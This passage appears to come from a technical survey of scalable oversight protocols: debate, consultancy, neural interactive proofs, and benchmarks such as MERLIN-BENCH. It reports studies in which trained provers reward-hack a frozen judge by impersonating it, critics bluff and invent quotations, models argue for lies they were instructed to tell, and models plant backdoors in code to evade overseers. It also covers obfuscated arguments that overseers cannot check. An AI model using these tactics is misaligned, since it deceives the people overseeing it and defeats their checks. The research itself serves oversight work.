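The last column is calculated from the printed formula, with an expert arguing for the truth half the time. Debate improved on the naive judge by three to five percentage points. Having four turns instead of two, or having the debaters speak at the same time, made no significant difference.

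The consultancy result is relevant to nip because consultancy, in which one judge questions one expert, is close to an untrained version of it. The judge did much worse when questioning the expert than when reading a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants also had different instructions from the propaganda and debate experts. They were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. On code, by contrast, even untrained verifiers did better with a prover than alone. The consultancy comparison suggests that asking questions can hurt an untrained judge's performance, but it does not show how a trained judge would do.

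Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that debate had a higher ASD when the experts had higher expected scores, and they took this as a sign that debate would keep working as models improve. In a simultaneous debate, though, both measures depend only on the probability the judge gives to the right answer, and they rise together whenever that probability is above one half, so part of the trend follows from how the measures are defined.

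The version without logarithms is just a rescaling of the last column in the table. It has an advantage over ordinary accuracy because the procedure gives truthful and lying experts equal weight, however honest current models are. The lies still come from models instructed to lie. A prover trained against the judge might find more persuasive lies, which would lower the ASD.

The ASD is also an average over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the question with the lowest ASD as well, but even that would not establish validity. Suppose that p_T and p_F are the probabilities with which a verifier accepts true and false claims:

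| Question | p_T | p_F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The protocol gives an agent the right incentive, since it does better by telling the truth on both questions. But the verifier rejects the true claim in question 2 with probability 0.5 and accepts the false claim in question 1 with probability 0.7. These errors add up to 1.2, so the system is not valid. A protocol can therefore be useful for training a prover to be honest without being reliable enough to verify an untrusted prover's claims.

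### Success against a growing capability gap

A test with one pair of models doesn't show how a protocol performs as the gap in ability between prover and verifier grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures this gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. Engels and colleagues had many models play each other, both as overseers and as opponents trying to evade oversight. They rated each model in each role and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

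*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimates that when a model's general Elo rating is 400 points above its overseer's, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time when the overseer has to find a backdoor in code. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one.

The debates were about other questions, so the figures do not show that debate is a better protocol for checking code. A win can also have little to do with oversight. In the code game, the opponent lost if its backdoor did not work, and stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. If every protocol used the same task and provers, the Elo method could show which one loses accuracy most slowly as the gap grows.

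### MERLIN-BENCH

MERLIN-BENCH, published in November 2026, tests provers against fixed verifiers. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a language-model agent a true claim and a protocol. The agent may write and run its own code, and has ten minutes and one attempt to convince a program that checks proofs by exact rules.

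The 100 cases come from 15 families of problems, in three tiers. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, two OpenAI models, are means over three runs.

| Tier | What the agent does | Families | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends one written proof, such as a flow through a network | 6 | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| 2 | Answers a verifier's challenges, usually over several rounds | 6 | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
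| 3 | Writes a proof for an existing checker: Lean, Dafny or DRAT | 3 | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | | 15 | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Tier 2 includes the hidden-coin graph protocol, run with 24 separate challenges. Shu and colleagues prove that every verifier in this tier accepts a false claim with probability below one in eight million. Five of the six families also have a completeness error of 0, so in those families the verifier accepts an honest proof whatever random choices it makes.

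Failures therefore come from the agent, and Shu and colleagues examined one Tier 2 run of each model to see why. Sol failed 16 cases, 7 of which (44%) involved a "practice error", such as sending a malformed message, losing track of the exchange or breaking a rule about files or resources. Terra failed 31, 18 of which (58%) involved such an error. Practice errors were not always the only cause, since the agent could also lack a workable method.

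Tests with extra instructions indicate that Terra had trouble following the protocol, but more trouble finding the proof. It passed 9 of the 40 cases with the standard prompt and 14 with practical advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time to submit. With general hints about the mathematics it still passed 9, although more of its failed attempts were on the right track. It passed 22 when given an explanation of how the particular case was built and a strategy for solving it.

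The scores also depend on the software around the model. On 18 of the Tier 1 cases, Sol passed 12 with its tools and 2 without them. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 of the Tier 2 cases with its own agent software and 7 with OpenAI's Codex. The selection of cases may also have favoured Sol, because Shu and colleagues kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given a reference solution and at least one weaker model failed it without one.

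MERLIN-BENCH measures whether a prover can find a proof and deliver it in the form a protocol requires. This matters for completeness in systems like nip, because a capable prover that garbles its messages can make a verifier reject a true claim. The benchmark doesn't test whether a learned verifier is sound, since every claim in it is true and its verifiers' soundness is proved mathematically. Shu and colleagues propose a later version in which an agent tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, and scores only if the verifiers accept exactly one. That version could include open problems, but its verifiers would still be fixed.

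### The open codebase

Hammond and Adam-Day released their software for training learned verifiers, and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs Experiments* explains how to use it. Users choose a scenario, a training method and a dataset by name, and can add new protocols, training algorithms and kinds of task. The models can be OpenAI's or open-weight models run on the user's own machines. One set of parameters records everything needed to repeat an experiment.

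Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also released SOlib, a library for adding protocols and calculating their ASD. It prompts models but does not train them. Hammond and Adam-Day's code could complement SOlib by letting a researcher run the frozen-verifier test missing from the code experiment and record how often the verifier accepts true and false claims.

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published results using Hammond and Adam-Day's code. Sedoc and colleagues call *Neural Interactive Proofs* the closest comparison to their own work, but their study used untrained models and does not claim formal soundness. The ranking of the trained protocols on code therefore depends on one team's experiments.

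## Protocol comparisons with larger language models

Only Hammond and Adam-Day appear to have published experiments that train a verifier to question a language model. The evidence from larger models comes from related protocols, mainly debate and consultancy. Debate usually beat consultancy, the protocol most similar to nip, whereas nip beat debate on code after ordinary training.

### Debate against consultancy

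Consultancy is close to an untrained version of nip. The consultant's assigned answer is right half the time, just as half the programs the nip prover defended were correct. The main difference is that nobody trains the consultancy judge to ask good questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared the two protocols on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. GPT-4-Turbo played the experts, who could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only a question, two possible answers, the experts' arguments and any quotations that software had matched to the story. The experts had no special training, but for each argument they wrote 16 drafts and sent the one that another model rated most persuasive.

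| Protocol | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With language models, the judge in consultancy does only slightly better than chance. When the expert is right half the time, the judge's average error on right answers plus its average error on wrong ones equals twice its overall error rate. That sum is 0.92 here, compared with 1 for a judge that ignores the expert and tosses a coin.

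Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. A consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so a judge that always believed its consultant would be 50% accurate, and greater persuasiveness pulls accuracy towards that level. Debate avoids this because the judge cannot believe both sides.

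Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debaters, again on QuALITY. Their models debated copies of themselves and learned to prefer the arguments that did better with a trained judge. They were the first to show that training models to win debates can make the judge more accurate. They also tried a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads an argument for each answer, each written without seeing the other. According to *Confirmation bias*, this was the strongest of their baselines. Part of debate's advantage therefore seems to come from the judge reading both sides, even if they don't reply to each other.

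*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) widened the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the experts, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every task, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge had all the information the experts had.

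Debate did not clearly improve on judging without an expert. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than alone, while the improvement for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to follow the arguments and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from experts no stronger than itself.

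The study also tested experts who chose their own answers. On the text questions with no hidden information, the expert chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge was about as easy to convince when the expert had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen rightly. In debate, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also doubted some right ones. For soundness, this result is a stronger argument for debate than the difference in average accuracy.

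### Why the questioned expert lost there and won on code

Some of the difference comes from whether the judge can see the text. When only the consultant has read the story, the consultant chooses which passages to quote, and the judge does not know what to ask about. In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that the first debater left out. A verifier checking code can see the whole program and query any line.

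Debate also outperformed consultancy in one comparison on code, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model write a program and argue for it, then compared judges who also heard from a critic with judges who did not. For Qwen3.5-122B with the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge, adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 points with their main prompt and 7 with a simpler one. For two other pairs of models on the same problems, it made no measurable difference. The consultants argued for answers they had reached themselves, so forced lying cannot explain the gain. However, the judges asked no questions.

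The verifier's starting bias probably matters more, because one-sided advocacy helps a verifier that accepts too little and harms one that already accepts too much. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier in Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment, rejected too many correct programs, so a prover that always argued for acceptance moved its judgments in a useful direction. Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy likewise made judges agree with the proposed answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 30% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Uninformative encouragement could raise those acceptance rates to 65% and 35%, and accuracy to 65%. More encouragement would raise the rates to 90% and 70%, and accuracy would fall back to 60%.

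The remaining possible explanation is training, since a verifier can learn from labelled examples to discount advocacy, and a consultancy judge gets no such training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even untrained verifiers judged code better with a prover than without one. Training a consultancy judge on labelled questions, with the text visible, would separate these causes, but nobody seems to have done it.

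There is little evidence that an untrained judge's questions help. Khan and colleagues let judges question the debaters in one version of their protocol, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues left this version out of their study because it had brought no improvement with either human or model judges. They also cut debate and consultancy from three turns to one and saw no significant effect. A preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues also found no significant benefit from judges' questions. In their debates, an answer, one independent critique and a verdict gave most of the benefit without rebuttals and at lower cost.

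These results mean that developers should not expect much from simply prompting a model to ask questions. The results don't refute nip, whose central idea is that a verifier can *learn* what to ask.

### Judges that are too weak to use an argument

In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues report that debate beats consultancy once the judge's capability passes some threshold. Their May paper put more weight on the critic being better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also described what went wrong in the two pairs where debate failed: once a critic entered the conversation, the judges checked the answer themselves much less often and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise.

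Human judges may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a consultant changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

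The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than it sounds. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements.

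The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of language model judges. GPT-5.2, with no beliefs planted in its instructions, improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started almost level and moved in opposite directions, so a judge's accuracy without a debate does not predict whether a debate will help it.

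### Training provers against a judge that never changes

All but one of these comparisons used experts that had no training in persuading the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, supplied that training by reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics problems. The prover was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze throughout. They compared three sources of reward:

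- **One prover.** The judge reads a solution and votes eight times on whether its final answer is right. The prover's reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate.** The same network also plays a critic, who attacks the solution before the judge votes. The critic's reward is the share of votes against.
- **Answer key.** A program compares the final answer with the correct one. This shows roughly how well the prover could do with a perfect judge.

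The one-prover version is adp with an untrained verifier. It is also close to the frozen-verifier test that Anil and colleagues used, which the code experiment lacks.

The judge failed that test. During training, the prover's reward rose while the accuracy of its answers fell. The prover learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, such as a claim that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments like these. The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

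With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and the prover no longer impersonated anyone. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with one prover and 77.3% with the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

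Freezing the judge made it move first, as the theory of prover–verifier games requires, but it committed to the strategy it already had rather than one chosen with the prover's best reply in mind.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a smaller model in a similar way on easier problems. The accuracy of its solutions rose, but its critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

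A further experiment weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the prover answer the critique made the judge more reliable again and raised prover accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal had added nothing. This result qualifies the finding that rebuttals are unnecessary, which came from models that had not been trained to win.

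Two other results bear on nip. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the *correct* verdict, the critic learned only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise right answers itself. They suggest that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too noisy. In nip the verifier would also be learning, which might help, but nobody has tried it at this scale. The same researchers also instructed provers to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. A prover prompted to lie is therefore a poor substitute for one that has learned to lie because lying is rewarded.

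### Questioning a prover without training either model

Unlike the trained comparisons, prover–verifier deliberation, the protocol of Sedoc and colleagues described earlier, lets the verifier ask questions and involves no training. It is meant to separate answers a user can rely on from those that need another look. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

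Sedoc and colleagues compared the protocol with two common ways of sorting answers. In self-consistency, one model answers each question eight times, and an answer counts as reliable only if all eight agree. In multi-agent debate, three copies of a model read each other's answers and revise them over two rounds. Unlike debate as Irving and colleagues define it, this method has no judge. The table gives their main results on GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering the questions.

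| Method | Model calls per question | Share marked reliable | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, Sonnet playing both roles | 1 | 63% | 83.9% |
| Deliberation with Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| Deliberation, Haiku told to challenge by default | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |
| Multi-agent debate | 9 | 95% | 85.7% |

Deliberation is cheap, and some of its calls go to a smaller model. But self-consistency with eight calls gives a more reliable set of answers at almost the same coverage. In the first row, Sonnet questioning itself in a single call was almost as accurate as deliberation on the answers it marked reliable, although it marked fewer of them. This weakens any claim that the questioning is what makes deliberation's answers reliable.

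An appendix instead reports 93.5% accuracy on 54.5% of the questions for Sonnet and Haiku, and Zhang and colleagues use these figures when they analyse the pairing. Out of 198 questions, about 24 wrong answers would be marked reliable under the headline result, but only 7 under the appendix figures. A separate verifier is well worth having if the appendix figures are right, but it mostly increases coverage if the headline figures are.

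Self-consistency and deliberation catch different mistakes. On the 54% of questions where both methods marked Sonnet's answer reliable, 96.3% of the answers were right. Of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, deliberation withheld 8. Self-consistency gives no protection against a prover that lies consistently, because all eight samples would repeat the same lie.

### Errors on true and false claims

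Zhang and colleagues split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right, which makes them comparable with completeness and soundness. In the table, the verifier "accepts" an answer only if the prover never revised it.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers not accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 0.48 |
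| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 32% | 1.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 37% | 0.63 |

These are average errors, and the worst-case errors that define validity are at least as high. A sum above 1 therefore rules out a valid system unless the excess is due to sampling error, which could explain a sum of 1.07. On the harder questions, Haiku performed at chance or worse. Sedoc and colleagues think it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. A stronger pair of models did much better on the same questions, but because both models changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

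The provers in these runs gave their honest best answers. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which they told Sonnet to defend a wrong option on every GPQA question, without telling Haiku. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance.

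Both rates are lower than the 15% of honest mistakes that Haiku accepted, but the questions differ. Sonnet makes honest mistakes on questions it finds hard, and Haiku probably finds those hard too. The instructed lies covered every question, including many where a wrong answer is easy to spot. A low acceptance rate for instructed lies is therefore weak evidence of how an overseer would do on the questions where it most needs help.

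### When more rounds help

If one round of questions catches some lies, it is tempting to ask for more. Zhang and colleagues work out when that pays, for a person who checks a model's claim step by step. Two bounds describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

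In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing one check is then at most 1 − c(1 − q), and its chance of passing n checks is at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ. If the model gives an adequate reply to each check with probability at least a, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Both bounds fall as n grows, so adding checks rejects more false claims but also more true ones.

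In the paper's illustration, q is 0.2, the model always replies adequately, and c starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points per check as the person tires. The person wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. One check is too few because a false claim could pass it 21% of the time. Two to eleven checks meet both targets, but with twelve, the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims drops below 80%.

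In some reviews, no number of checks gives a reliable result. Suppose a conference schedule has 100 requirements, one of which may be broken, and the organiser checks one at random each time, correctly 90% of the time. To keep false acceptances to 5%, the organiser must require 332 passed checks, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a valid schedule is then 0.9^332, which is practically zero. More rounds of the same kind would not help, so the organiser needs checks that cover more of the schedule or are easier to get right.

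This is one possible explanation for why three turns were no better than one. If an untrained judge's typical question has almost no chance of exposing a lie, q is close to 1 and extra rounds add almost nothing. The long conversations in nip would be worthwhile only if training the verifier lowered q. Zhang and colleagues can take q from the structure of some tasks, but they have to assume values for a and c. No human took part in their simulations, so how reliably people carry out such checks remains unmeasured.

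### Arguments too long to check

Someone can sample the 100-requirement schedule fairly, but in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, the dishonest side writes the list. If a false claim rests on 100 plausible-looking steps and one is wrong, neither the judge nor the honest debater can find it. Debate requires the honest debater to name a faulty step, so it can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right. A nip verifier would also have to guess which step to ask about.

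Prover–estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in 2025, changes what the honest side has to do. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other debater, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true but does not have to say which is false. The prover may then dispute one probability as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim.

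Suppose the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%, so the argument does not establish its conclusion, even though the estimator has not found the flaw. A prover that does not know where the flaw is cannot tell which estimates are wrong, so it gains little by disputing one.

A correct proof that depends on all 100 steps may look just as doubtful to the estimator as a dishonest argument with the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a true claim has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Whether most claims about software or research have such arguments is an open question. I know of no reason to expect it in general for code, where a single wrong character can change the verdict.

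The experiments have mostly avoided the problem by limiting length. Hammond and Adam-Day capped messages at 150 words, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues capped critiques at the same length. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words for a whole transcript, and Carro and colleagues asked for at most 100 words per turn. These limits curb padding, but because of them no comparison has shown how well any protocol works when an argument is too long to check. No published experiment appears to have trained models with prover–estimator debate.

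### Verifiers that can run code

Verifiers can now run programs, unlike the one in Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, running a test brings c close to 1 because computers rarely make mistakes, but it does not raise q, which depends on whether the chosen input triggers the bug.

A verifier may not need a prover to find common bugs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 299 random tests will find it with 95% probability, and a computer can often run them in seconds. If it affects one input in a million, the same confidence takes about three million tests, but a critic who names a failing input reduces that to one. The useful critics in the code debates of Elasky and colleagues named such inputs, but a nip prover arguing for acceptance has a strong incentive to withhold them.

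When a task is described only in English, the provers can still argue about what the correct output is. That question is much narrower than whether the whole program is right, and a weak verifier has a better chance of answering it.
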